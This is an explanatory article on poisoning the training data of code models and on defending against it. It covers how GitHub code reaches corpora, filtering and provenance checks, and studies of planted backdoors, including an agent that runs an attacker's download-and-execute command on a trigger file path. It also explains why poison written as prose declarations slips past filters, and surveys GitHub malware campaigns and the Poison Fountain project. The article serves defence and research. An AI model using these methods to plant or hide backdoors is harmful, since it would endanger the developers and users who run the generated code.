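# Protecting code models from poisoned training data: filtering, provenance and auditing of public code

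## How public code becomes training data and how it can be poisoned

Code models are language models that write and edit software. Some complete lines in a programmer's editor, and others carry out whole programming tasks as agents. Developers train them on very large collections of source code, mostly written by people they do not know, and anyone with a free account on a hosting site can publish code that may be collected. An attacker can exploit this through data poisoning, which means placing material in the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. To protect a model, developers can check where code comes from, remove duplicates and scan files before training, or examine the trained model for unwanted behavior.

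Schuster, Song and colleagues first showed that code completion models can be poisoned in *You Autocomplete Me* (2020). An attacker who added a few specially written files to the training data could lead a model to recommend ECB, an insecure encryption mode that reveals which blocks of a message are identical.

Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) give a later example in *TrojanPuzzle*, using Flask, a toolkit for building websites in Python. A typical Flask function receives a visitor's request, fills in a page template and sends back the result. Flask supplies a safe function for filling in the template, but a programmer can also call the underlying template engine directly. The page may look the same, but the direct call skips Flask's built-in protections, so text that one visitor typed can run as a script in another visitor's browser, a flaw called cross-site scripting. Yan, Arora and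 colleagues (2026) use the same example in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* and point out that a casual reader would not easily spot the difference, since both versions are valid code and fit their surroundings. An attacker could publish a Flask file containing the unsafe call, hoping that a future model will learn to suggest it to other programmers.

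### From a commit to a trained model

The file starts in a repository, which holds a project's files and the revision history of each. GitHub, the hosting site that most of this research focuses on, compares a repository to a project's folder. The author saves the file with a commit, which records a change to one or more files, has a unique ID, and shows who made the change and when. Other users can fork the repository to get a personal copy they can change freely, or star it to bookmark it or show appreciation.

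To reach a model, the file has to get into a corpus, the collection of files or documents from which the model learns. One of the fullest public accounts of how this happens comes from *The Stack v3*, an open dataset of source code released in 2026 by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Nvidia and JetBrains are among the companies that trained models on earlier versions, according to the newsletter article *Fresh Data for Coding Models*.

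The dataset's builders compiled a list of every GitHub repository that appeared in GH Archive, a log of public activity on the site, or in the records of Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code. For each repository, a crawler downloaded only the latest version of the default branch, which is usually the main line of development. It skipped binary files, files larger than 5 megabytes, and forks with fewer than five stars. By 7 August 2025 it had collected 224 million repositories. The attacker's file is collected without special effort, because a repository that is not a fork needs no stars.

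Then the filters begin. Hugging Face dropped files under licences that restrict reuse and stored exact copies only once. Next came near-deduplication, which removes files that are almost, but not exactly, the same as others. The method cuts each file into overlapping runs of five tokens (a token is a word, a symbol or a fragment of one) and estimates how many runs two files share:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

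Here A and B are the sets of runs in the two files, and J, the Jaccard similarity, is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. Pairs that score 0.7 or more go into the same cluster, and one file per cluster stays in the training set, with first preference for the copy from the most-starred repository. Further rules drop files with very long lines, too few letters or large blocks of encoded data. A separate model replaces names, passwords and email addresses with placeholders.

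The Flask file passes the quality rules as long as it looks like normal code, since the rules measure how the text looks and not what the program does. Obscure repositories can also get in, and the training set includes one with five commits and no stars. Hugging Face warns that the dataset "may contain malicious code". Other builders are stricter in some respects. The pretraining project *daVinci-LLM* (2026) took only repositories with at least 10 stars from its own crawl of GitHub. In *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) ran an antivirus scanner over the previous version of The Stack, but a scanner that looks for known malware is unlikely to flag a web page with a weak function call.

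The remaining data, which for The Stack v3 is 173 million repositories and about 4.9 trillion tokens, is ready for pretraining. This is the first and largest training stage, and it uses mostly public text and code. Later stages, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, are called post-training and turn the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. Public repositories are also used after pretraining. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a stage between pretraining and post-training that takes repositories from a pretraining corpus and puts each file near the files it imports. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) notes that training sets for coding agents replay repositories at thousands of past commits. One planted file may therefore reach the same model more than once.

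### What the attacker can and cannot do

The attacker can publish code, but does not decide which repositories a crawler visits or which files pass the filters, and does not see the training code or the model's weights. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied comments planted on web pages and call this kind of influence "indirect and probabilistic". Aghakhani and colleagues stress that the attacker does not need to know the model's architecture either. An attacker with access to the training process could do much more, but Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, classify that as model poisoning, a separate threat. Graf and colleagues assume that an attacker can run publicly released filtering tools on a draft before posting it, so a fully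 documented pipeline helps attackers as well as auditors.

The central quantity for a defender is the inclusion probability, the chance that an item an attacker tries to plant ends up in the final corpus. Graf and colleagues break it into three factors:

P(included) = P(attacker can place it) × P(crawler captures it) × P(filters keep it)

Each factor after the first is conditional on success at the earlier steps. The first factor is small on the open web, because few pages accept comments from strangers, but it is close to one on GitHub, where attackers can put nearly anything in their own repositories. Keeping the file out of the training data then depends almost entirely on collection and filtering.

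The poison count is the number of poisoned documents in a corpus, and the poison rate is their share of it. For example, 250 poisoned files make up 0.025% of a corpus of a million files and 0.000025% of a corpus of a billion. The distinction matters because the count an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the corpus grows. It was around 250 in the experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

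If the attack works, the model has a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that it shows only when a trigger is present. The trigger is the text or situation that activates the backdoor, and the payload is the output the attacker wants. In the Flask case, the trigger is a programmer writing a function that returns a web page, and the payload is the unsafe call. Schuster and colleagues explain that attacks on code rely on such ordinary triggers because the attacker cannot change what the victim types, and so has to choose a situation that the victim will reach unaided. Yan and colleagues, however, use "backdoor" only for attacks that also require a special trigger in the prompt.

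Researchers report the attack success rate, the share of triggered tests in which the model produces the payload. This rate depends a good deal on how they count successes. Aghakhani and colleagues poisoned 0.2% of the fine-tuning set for a model with 350 million parameters, then tested the model on prompts it had not seen. With plain poison files, at least one of ten suggestions was insecure for about 42% of prompts, averaged over four kinds of vulnerability. With fifty suggestions per prompt, the figure was 57%. A programmer who reads only the top suggestion would see the payload for a smaller share of prompts.

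### Planted flaws, general damage and honest mistakes

The Flask file is a case of targeted poisoning, which aims at vulnerable suggestions in a chosen context and leaves the model's other work intact. (Schuster and colleagues use "targeted" more narrowly, for attacks on the users of one repository or the code of one developer.)

Untargeted poisoning tries to lower the overall quality of the model. The published methods for code are meant to protect a dataset by spoiling it for anyone who trains on it without permission. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Train in Vain*, inserted short, harmless but useless fragments into working Java programs. When they altered 10% of a set of 100,000 functions, models fine-tuned on the set gained little from it. An earlier method, CoProtector, had deterred training only when it altered the whole dataset. Ten per cent is an enormous share for an outsider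 to supply, equal to some 17 million repositories in The Stack v3. The proportion may differ in pretraining, since the result concerns fine-tuning, but on this evidence causing general damage is far harder than planting a single habit.

Much insecure code enters the corpus by accident. Schuster and colleagues observe that programmers still choose ECB encryption mode on their own and that obsolete security protocols remain common in old code. Snapshots also become outdated. Chopra cites a finding that 17% of the files in The Stack v2 had newer versions in their own repositories, including bug fixes. A vulnerable suggestion from a model therefore does not prove an attack. Intent makes little difference when filtering by code content, because a rule against the unsafe Flask call removes both planted and accidental copies.

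### How code differs from prose

A web page usually enters a corpus without its earlier versions, but a code repository keeps its history. In a random sample of 306 active GitHub repositories, Chopra found that the history of a typical one holds the equivalent of 19 copies of its current code, or 13 counting only files that still exist. Code that maintainers deleted long ago can therefore still end up in training data. Snapshot corpora such as The Stack v3 leave this history out, but newer training sets include all of it. Chopra also traced real bug fixes in 12 well-known Python projects and found each fix in a median of 18 later versions of the files it had changed. An unnoticed malicious line would persist in the same way, so a single commit could produce a dozen or more poisoned documents.

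Programmers also copy code wholesale. One study that Chopra cites classed 70% of GitHub files as clones. Copying can carry a poisoned file into repositories with better reputations than the one it came from, though it also creates many duplicates that deduplication can remove.

A static analyser, a program that looks for faults in code without running it, can also search millions of files for one dangerous pattern. No comparable tool can detect that a paragraph of prose is false. However, the regularity of code can make poisoning harder to spot. Yan and colleagues warn that repetitive output is a poor sign of poisoning in a code model, because harmless programs repeat the same idioms too.

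Finally, people run the code that the model writes. Unlike a false sentence, an unsafe call can cause harm without persuading anyone, once it is in a program. Aghakhani and colleagues assume that the victim will accept suggestions with little vetting, based on an experiment in which participants with a code-suggestion model produced more security vulnerabilities than those without one.

### Where a defender can stop the planted file

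The first chance to exclude a poisoned file is at the source. If the Flask file is in a new repository with no stars, a star threshold like the one in *daVinci-LLM* excludes it, along with many legitimate projects by beginners. Attackers may be able to get past the threshold by buying stars, since Schuster and colleagues found services that claimed to sell them.

A defender can also check a file's provenance, the record of where it came from, who wrote and changed it, and when. If the attacker slipped the unsafe call into somebody else's project, the record might show a newcomer replacing a safe function with an unsafe one, which looks suspicious even if the finished file does not. Snapshot corpora preserve only part of this record. Hugging Face keeps the repository's name, the commit ID, the star count and a timestamp, but not the sequence of changes, so a defender would have to get that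 from GitHub.

Near-deduplication can also remove some poisoned files. In the simplest attack that Aghakhani and colleagues describe, the attacker takes a real file and replaces a safe call with an unsafe one, so the poisoned file is nearly identical to the original. If both are in the crawl, near-deduplication should put them in one cluster, and a rule that keeps the most-starred copy should usually discard the poisoned one. This protection is a side effect of deduplication, and it doesn't catch poisoned files written from scratch.

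The most direct check examines the content of each file. Using a published rule for the static analyser Semgrep, Aghakhani and colleagues identified all the plain poison files in the Flask example, though later attacks hide the payload from such rules. A filter's recall is the share of poisoned (or vulnerable) files that it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless files that it wrongly flags. At the scale of pretraining, the false-positive rate can matter as much as recall. In a corpus of 10 million files, 250 of them poisoned, a filter with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would catch 225 poisoned files, miss 25, and flag about 100,000 harmless ones. Only about one flagged file in 445 would be poisoned, which is too low a proportion for checking by hand to be practical, so the developer would have to either delete all the flagged files or ignore the filter.

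Anything that passes all of these checks shapes the model, though clean post-training may weaken the effect. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that favoured one company over another, then tuned them on clean instructions. The 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the planted preference, and the 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%. These results don't establish whether a tendency to write unsafe Flask code would fade as readily.

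Auditing a model after training is the last resort. CodeScan, a tool built by Yan and colleagues, does this without access to the training data or the model's internals. It adds one candidate token at a time to a set of harmless prompts, collects the model's completions, and reduces them to their grammatical structure so that differences in variable names don't matter. If the same structure keeps appearing, a language model judges whether it contains the vulnerability the auditor is looking for. Across 117 models, CodeScan's average F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, was about 0.98. But the auditor has to name the vulnerability in advance and supply suitable prompts, so an audit for weak encryption would miss the Flask backdoor. Even when the audit correctly detects poisoning, a model poisoned in pretraining may have to be retrained from scratch.

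## How many poisoned documents a model needs

The figure of 250 poisoned files in the filtering example above comes from Souly and colleagues, whose 2025 pretraining experiments on poisoning were the largest up to that time. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the corpus. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for instance, used 0.1%. On that assumption, large models are fairly safe because they train on large corpora. Poisoning 0.1% of The Stack v3 would take almost 5 billion tokens of the attacker's own text. If the attacker needs a fixed number of documents instead, a bigger corpus gives no protection, and a filter has to find the same few hundred files among more harmless ones.

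### Gibberish on command

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the corpus ranged from 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest. To separate the effect of model size from that of corpus size, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual number of tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and ran every combination with three random seeds, producing 72 models.

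Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says the team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it at any point during pretraining. To reliably measure a backdoor that produces vulnerable code, they would have had to fine-tune each model to write code first.

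The measure was perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

Here n is the number of tokens in the output, and p is the probability of each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 is roughly equivalent to picking among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. The team had each model continue 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity of the two sets of outputs. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text is then noticeably garbled.

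The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's standard corpus and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's.

Anthropic's published charts do show some differences between model sizes, though. With 250 poisoned documents, the smallest model learned the backdoor last, about three quarters of the way through training, and its perplexity rose roughly half as much as that of the others. With 500, the four curves are hard to tell apart. Larger models were therefore no harder to poison in this range, and may have been slightly easier near the threshold. The two largest began to produce gibberish after training on between 100 and 125 poisoned documents, which fits the failure of the runs that had only 100.

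### Poison count against poison rate

The attack still worked in the 72 runs even though the poison rate fell as the corpus grew. Souly and colleagues then varied the rate directly using Pythia, a family of open models with published copies saved at many points in training. They resumed pretraining the 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point, with documents that switch from English to German after a trigger. Switching languages is more demanding than producing gibberish because the output still has to be sensible text.

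A model trains on batches of examples, updating its weights after each batch. The team varied both the share of poisoned examples within a poisoned batch and how often such batches appeared, for overall poison rates between 0.1% and 5%. Runs with very different poison rates reached similar attack success rates once they had processed the same number of poisoned examples.

The model also needed somewhat more poisoned examples when they were packed densely into batches. The team guesses that the model has to go through a certain number of separate updates that contain poison, and dense batches concentrate the examples in too few updates. In a test with batches made entirely of poison, the attack succeeded after about four batches of 1,024 examples, whether the model was a quarter of the way through pretraining or almost finished. An outside attacker's files would normally be spread thinly through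 the corpus, so if that is right, the attacker would need fewer of them.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model that the team taught to switch languages, they fitted this formula:

S = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

S is the attack success rate, n the size of the fine-tuning set and β the number of poisoned examples. As β grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1. The size of the set has little effect. According to the formula, increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the β needed for 80% success by only about a sixth. In the runs themselves, attacks on sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples all passed 80% success at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The formula fitted to the Pythia runs does not include n.

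Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same data, so the fitted formulas are a poor basis for extrapolation. Applying them to The Stack v3 would mean extrapolating to a corpus almost 19 times the size of the largest one the team tested. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) treats the scaling question mathematically, with exponents that depend on the regime.

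### What later clean training removes

A poisoned model is usually trained on a lot of clean text afterward. When Souly and colleagues gave their poisoned Pythia models at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining, the attack success rate declined slowly. In one test the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop took longer than the last. The rate of decline differed across three ways of mixing in the poison, with no pattern that the team felt able to explain.

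Clean training also made the backdoor harder to find. Right after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German for phrases that only resembled the trigger. Those false activations soon became rare, while the real trigger kept working much of the time. An auditor who tries approximate triggers would be more likely to find the backdoor soon after poisoning than later. Ordinary capability tests don't help detect it, since a poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean one on each of eight benchmarks.

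Post-training was more effective. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on up to 2,000 German questions answered in English, and the attack success rate dropped almost to zero. But this test favoured the defender, because the examples trained the model directly against the planted behaviour, and a real developer does not know what has been planted. They acknowledge that they did not test realistic post-training.

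*Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* tested whether the effects of poisoned pre-training data survive post-training in chatbots with up to 7 billion parameters. At a poison rate of 0.1%, three of four attacks measurably persisted. One of them, which made the model produce gibberish, persisted even at 0.001%, or about a million tokens in a corpus of 100 billion. The fourth attack, which mostly failed to persist, was a jailbreak meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, the behaviour that safety training targets.

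### A backdoor that runs commands

A poisoned coding agent can do much more damage than a model that outputs gibberish, because the agent acts on the user's machine. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poison in the pretraining corpus alone could make an agent run an attacker's command. The command downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so the backdoor stays useful long after the model's release.

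The team pretrained three models from scratch, using the Qwen3 architecture at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages, with poison making up 0.1% of the tokens. The team then post-trained the models on clean data in three stages. The first stage used about 150,000 example answers, many of them terminal commands. The second used pairs of answers to train the models to prefer the safer one. The third used reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, with automatic checks of the results. The simulated attacker knew none of this, including the format in which the finished agent would receive its messages.

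Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of trigger. One was a string of symbols that hardly ever occurs in normal text, so an attacker would have to place it where the agent will read it, for instance on a web page. The other was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name. People at that company would type such paths anyway, so, as with the Flask trigger, the attacker need not do anything after the model's release.

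For each trigger, the team wrote about 1,000 new prompts and had the agent answer each one 32 times. They counted a prompt as a success if at least one answer contained the command, because a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The table gives the results after all three stages of post-training, averaged over three runs, with the lowest and highest run in brackets. It also gives the chance of success on a single try.

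| Parameters | File path, at least 1 of 32 | File path, single try | Rare string, at least 1 of 32 | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |

The largest agent ran the command about half the time it encountered the file path. The rare string triggered the command far less often, and its successes were concentrated in a minority of prompts. In one run of the largest model with the rare string, the average success rate p was just under 4% per try. If every prompt had that same chance, the probability of at least one success in 32 tries would be 1 − (1 − p)^32, or 73%. Only 20% of prompts succeeded at least once, so most never produced the command while some did so repeatedly.

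The file-path backdoor did not depend on memorised paths. After the first stage of post-training, it activated in the largest model on 92.0% of prompts containing new paths and 92.2% of prompts containing paths from the poisoned documents. Producing the payload without the trigger might give the backdoor away, but the post-trained models never did this on an ordinary set of command-line requests, and did it in at most 0.06% of answers to other requests without the trigger. Poisoned and clean models also scored about the same on general benchmarks.

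Post-training on clean data made the backdoor more effective. Straight after pretraining, the backdoor in the 4-billion-parameter model had an average success rate of 0.4% with the rare string and 30.2% with the file path, though one of the three file-path runs reached 85%. After the first stage of post-training, the averages were 13.1% and 92.0%, and the two later stages changed them little. Hu and colleagues explain that the rates were lower before post-training because the base model had not yet learned to answer in the agent's format. An audit of the base model could therefore find almost no sign of a backdoor that becomes effective after post-training.

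This backdoor persisted when the German one vanished, plausibly because training directly targeted the behaviour the German backdoor produced, while the agent's clean examples taught it to use a terminal without correcting what it had learned about the trigger. A Flask backdoor might fall between the two. Post-training examples that include safe Flask functions would work against it. Reinforcement learning that only checks whether the program works might not, because the page looks the same with the safe or the unsafe call.

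### Stating a rule or showing an example

The wording of the poison mattered a great deal. Hu and colleagues wrote some documents as demonstrations, which imitated conversations where a user's message contains the trigger and an assistant replies with the command. They wrote others as declarations, which stated in ordinary prose that the command belongs with the trigger, in styles such as a manual page, a forum answer or a commit message.

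Declarations worked better than demonstrations, even though demonstrations look more like what the agent will later see. With the file path, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 92.7% after reading declarations and 3.2% after reading demonstrations. With the rare string, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%.

The team suggests that a demonstration teaches a way of responding, which clean conversations easily overwrite, while a declaration teaches something more like a fact, which the model can apply in any format. They did not test this explanation separately. The comparison also isn't perfectly even, because they wrote the declarations in 50 styles and the demonstrations in only 20, and variety probably helps a backdoor generalise. Still, it is hard to attribute a gap of nearly 90 percentage points to that difference alone.

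This result makes a corpus harder to filter, because declarations lack the visible markers that a filter can search for in imitation conversations. In a code repository, declarations could appear in the documentation, comments or commit messages. A static analyser that looks for unsafe calls in the code would not flag them.

### Why 250 is not a general threshold

Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poison. They put 0.0005% of their 100-billion-token corpus at 2,500 documents, so the full 0.1% is about 500,000 documents. That is 2,000 times the number that sufficed for gibberish.

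Counting documents somewhat exaggerates the difference, because at these rates a poisoned document averages only about 200 tokens in the agent study, against 1,680 in the gibberish study. So 2,500 of the short documents contain about as many tokens as 250 of the long ones. The table below lists the runs from both studies in order. For the runs by Hu and colleagues, it shows the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 tries. Token counts are approximate.

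| Study | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Tested after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 100 | 170,000 | Pretraining | Failed at all four sizes |
| Souly and colleagues | 250 | 420,000 | Pretraining | Worked at all four sizes |
| Hu and colleagues | 250 | 50,000 | Post-training | 0% in five runs |
| Hu and colleagues | 2,500 | 500,000 | Post-training | 0% to 1.4% in four runs |
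| Hu and colleagues | 50,000 | 10 million | Post-training | 0.6% to 20.8% in three runs |
| Hu and colleagues | 500,000 | 100 million | Post-training | 10.5% (rare string) and 92.7% (file path) at 4 billion parameters |

Even with a similar number of tokens, the command backdoor barely worked. The 1.4% rate, or about 14 prompts in 1,000, comes from a single run of the largest model with the rare string. The same model never produced the command on those tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. A run with twenty times as many documents had a lower rate, 0.8%, which the team attributes to chance.

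The studies differ in at least two ways. The command is a more specific behaviour than gibberish because it has to contain the attacker's exact address, whereas any random tokens count as gibberish. The command also had to survive post-training, which the gibberish did not. Nobody has yet varied these two factors separately at this scale, so the experiments don't show how much each contributes to the gap.

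The runs also don't show whether the number of poisoned documents needed for the command stays constant as the corpus grows. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a corpus of 40 billion tokens reached 20.8%, while the 4-billion-parameter model with 100 billion tokens reached only 0.8%. If the count alone mattered, the results should have been closer. But each figure comes from one run, and changing only the random seed could produce a similarly large gap. At the full dose, the 4-billion-parameter model ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% across seeds.

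The same caution applies to model size. Hu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often on larger models whenever the corpus and the poison stayed the same, and they expect commercial-scale models to be at least as vulnerable. But size hardly mattered in the gibberish experiments, and Graf and colleagues saw a planted preference fade more in their larger model. The upward trend among the agents is steep, but it rests on three model sizes, and the largest is small by current standards.

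In Hu and colleagues' single-run comparison for the rare string, cutting the poison from 500,000 documents to 50,000, as a filter with 90% recall would, lowered success from 20.0% to 0.8%. That result is more encouraging than their conclusion that filters need near-perfect recall. However, they did not test a tenfold cut for the file path, the more dangerous trigger, and an attacker could publish more documents to make up for those filtered out. Both teams put their poison directly into the corpus, so their counts refer to documents that have already got past collection and filtering.

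### Poison without the trigger or the payload

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can learn to associate a trigger with a payload even when neither appears in the corpus, so a filter that searches the corpus for suspicious pairs would miss this one. The method is meant to protect datasets. An owner plants a secret prompt and response in this way, and can later test whether a model was trained on the data.

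The method relies on gradients, which describe how training on a given text would change a model's weights. The team first computed the gradient for the secret pair, g(secret). They then searched for other texts whose combined gradient points in nearly the same direction, by maximising

cos(g(secret), Σ g(poison))

The cosine is 1 when the two directions are the same. A model trained on the resulting texts changes much as it would if it had trained on the secret itself.

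Bouaziz and colleagues tested poisoning on models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, with poison making up less than 0.005% of the tokens. They scored how often the correct token was among the model's 20 most likely predictions, which is easier than getting the model to write the response. The score was 20% for the smallest model, 80% for the middle one and 100% for the largest. Further training on a billion clean tokens did not change the scores, although it used more text of the same kind and was not the post-training that produces an assistant.

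Here, too, the amount of poison seemed to matter more than the rate. In a separate test with the middle model and a single secret response, the team doubled the corpus from 5 to 10 billion tokens while halving the poison rate, and the score stayed at 25%. After another doubling, it was 20%. The team describes a "critical mass" of roughly 120,000 poisoned tokens. The 250 gibberish documents contained more than three times as many, but the two numbers aren't really comparable because success was measured differently.

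In its present form, the method poses little threat to a code corpus. The poisoned texts are jumbles of unrelated words, and a standard quality classifier rated them all as low quality. In a source file, they would probably not parse. But Bouaziz and colleagues did not try to disguise the texts, and they expect that later versions could be harder to spot. Searching for known payloads would not catch a disguised version.

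### Subtle flaws in code

Neither Souly and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues planted vulnerable code in a corpus of repositories. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it was unclear whether the near-constant count of poisoned documents would hold for behaviours such as backdooring code. A year later, Hu and colleagues still listed this as an open problem, describing an agent that adds subtle vulnerabilities tailored to each project it edits. Their payload was one fixed string, which a model may retain much more easily than a habit of writing flawed logic.

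Other related work from 2026 doesn't settle the question. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in coding agents, but they started from models that had already been post-trained. Yan and colleagues produced the vulnerable models for their scanner by fine-tuning. *Poison with Style* (2026) covers five types of vulnerability in code models. Poison added during fine-tuning is mixed into a much smaller dataset and has less training to survive afterwards, so the number of poisoned documents needed there can't simply be applied to pretraining.

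The Flask backdoor may be easier to plant than a tailored flaw, because its payload is a short call that changes little from one program to the next. But its common trigger could make it harder to plant. The trigger phrases in the gibberish study and the rare string in the agent study hardly ever occur in clean text, so nothing in the rest of the corpus counteracts the poison. A function that returns a web page occurs in every genuine Flask project, and most of those files would teach the model the safe call. Success with such a trigger may depend mainly on the share of poisoned files among all the Flask files in the corpus, which neither study measured.

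## What it takes to put poisoned repositories on GitHub

A real attacker has to publish the poisoned files in repositories that stay online until a crawler visits. The best evidence on how hard that is comes from criminals who have uploaded large amounts of malware to GitHub. They wanted developers' passwords and accounts, so their campaigns show how much an outsider can publish, but not how the material would affect a model.

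### Malware campaigns that published in bulk

*Over 100,000 Infected Repos Found on GitHub* (2024), a report by the security company Apiiro, describes a campaign that began in mid-2023 and grew sharply that November. By February 2024, Apiiro had detected more than 100,000 infected repositories. The attackers copied existing projects, such as bots for social media sites, added code that loads malware, and uploaded the copies under the original names. They then automatically forked each copy thousands of times and promoted the copies on forums and chat servers. They preferred obscure projects, where a developer is more likely to mistake a copy for the original.

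GitHub removed most of the forks automatically, usually within a few hours. Counting those, Apiiro estimated that there were millions of infected repositories. About 1% survived, leaving thousands online. The automatic removal mainly caught the mass forks, while many of the original uploads stayed up, as did copies the attackers had uploaded by hand. GitHub deleted most of the malicious repositories once it knew about them, but Apiiro wrote that the campaign was continuing.

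This kind of removal does little to protect a corpus. The crawler for The Stack v3 skipped forks with fewer than five stars, so GitHub was mostly deleting copies that such a crawler would ignore. The original uploads, which the crawler would collect, were more likely to survive.

A later campaign, FakeGit, relied on thousands of accounts. In *AgentBaiting* (2026), Island, a company that makes a browser for businesses, confirmed about 7,600 malicious repositories from about 6,600 accounts. More than 800 of the repositories posed as add-ons for AI agents, such as skills (packaged instructions for a task) and servers for the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting agents to outside tools).

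FakeGit's operators copied real projects or invented new ones, and published them from profiles that resembled those of real developers. One account name differed from the real developer's by a single character. Each repository's README, the page that introduces a project, told visitors to download a ZIP file containing the malware. Five of the ten examples Island lists had at least 10 stars, enough to meet the threshold in *daVinci-LLM*. Island deliberately included highly starred examples, so the proportion across the campaign may be much lower.

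Island doesn't say when repositories were removed, but it charted the creation dates of those that were still accessible. Creation of the AI-themed ones peaked in April 2026, three months before the report came out, so many had probably been online for weeks or longer. The chart omits repositories that GitHub had already removed, so it can't show what share survived.

Reports on similar campaigns also suggest slow removal. VPN Central's *109 fake GitHub repositories spread SmartLoader and StealC malware* reports that the security company Hexastrike found a group of 109 repositories that was active for at least seven weeks, with new ones still appearing on 12 April 2026. VPN Central's *Hackers Used 10,000 Fake GitHub Repositories to Spread Trojan Malware* reports that a researcher called Orchid counted roughly 10,000 repositories that used malicious ZIP files in June 2026. HEAL Security reported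 on a campaign of about that size in which the copies kept the original project's commit history and contributor list. GitHub removed the repositories the researcher had listed, but newly identified ones stayed up. These counts may overlap with Island's, since the campaigns used similar methods.

Most of this material would be ineffective at poisoning a code model. The crawler for The Stack v3 would skip FakeGit's ZIP files because they are binary, so only the README and some copied source code would enter the corpus. Near-deduplication should also remove many of the clones, though less reliably when the original has few stars. An attacker who wants to change a model needs code that is new and flawed, and two recent projects try to produce it.

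### Poison Fountain and Slopinator

Poison Fountain, which came to public attention in January 2026, is a web service that generates flawed code and text. Supporters who run websites forward requests from AI crawlers to the service, which returns a new document each time. The organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity, and Futurism quotes the project's site as saying "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous insider told The Register, a technology news site, that members work for major US AI companies. The insider also dismissed regulation as too late and called the project a weapon. Futurism's article includes no response from an AI company, and it is unclear from the article whether the companies can easily filter the material out.

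Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (*Anti-AI in the Wild*, 2026) tested this by collecting 2,000 responses from the service. Three members of the team checked 164 of the code files by hand and found defects in 109 (66.5%). Over half the files misused a real programming interface, and a similar share contained broken logic. In one file, a function was supposed to save a value if there was one and write "nothing" otherwise, but it did the reverse. The code was still valid, and every function it called exists.

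The team then ran the service's code through a reconstruction of the filters that Lozhkov and colleagues used for StarCoder 2. The code passed 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for unfiltered files from GitHub. Filtering hardly changed the share of defective files, which fell from 66.5% to 65.2%. Only between 0.1% and 50.8% of the service's prose passed, depending on which of three filtering pipelines for web text the team used. A rule that most words must contain a letter caused most of the removals, but it also rejects genuine technical documentation.

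Asking a language model to find the defects didn't work well either. The best of six models scored 0.57 for agreement with the human labels, while the humans scored 0.92 among themselves, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The six included small models such as GPT-5.4-mini, so a stronger model might do better, at a higher cost per file.

There is little sign that Poison Fountain's output has spread. Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many text corpora draw on, and found 14 documents from the service captured between January and June 2026, all from the developer's site. The one independent site they identified as serving Poison Fountain's output did not appear in the archive. According to the blog bubbles.town, the project aims to serve a terabyte of poison a day by the end of 2026.

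The project's Reddit forum also seems to depend heavily on one person, the developer, who wrote 53.6% of the posts with a known author. The developer also released 11 new versions of the generator between February and June. Each update reaches every participating website without any work by the site's owner.

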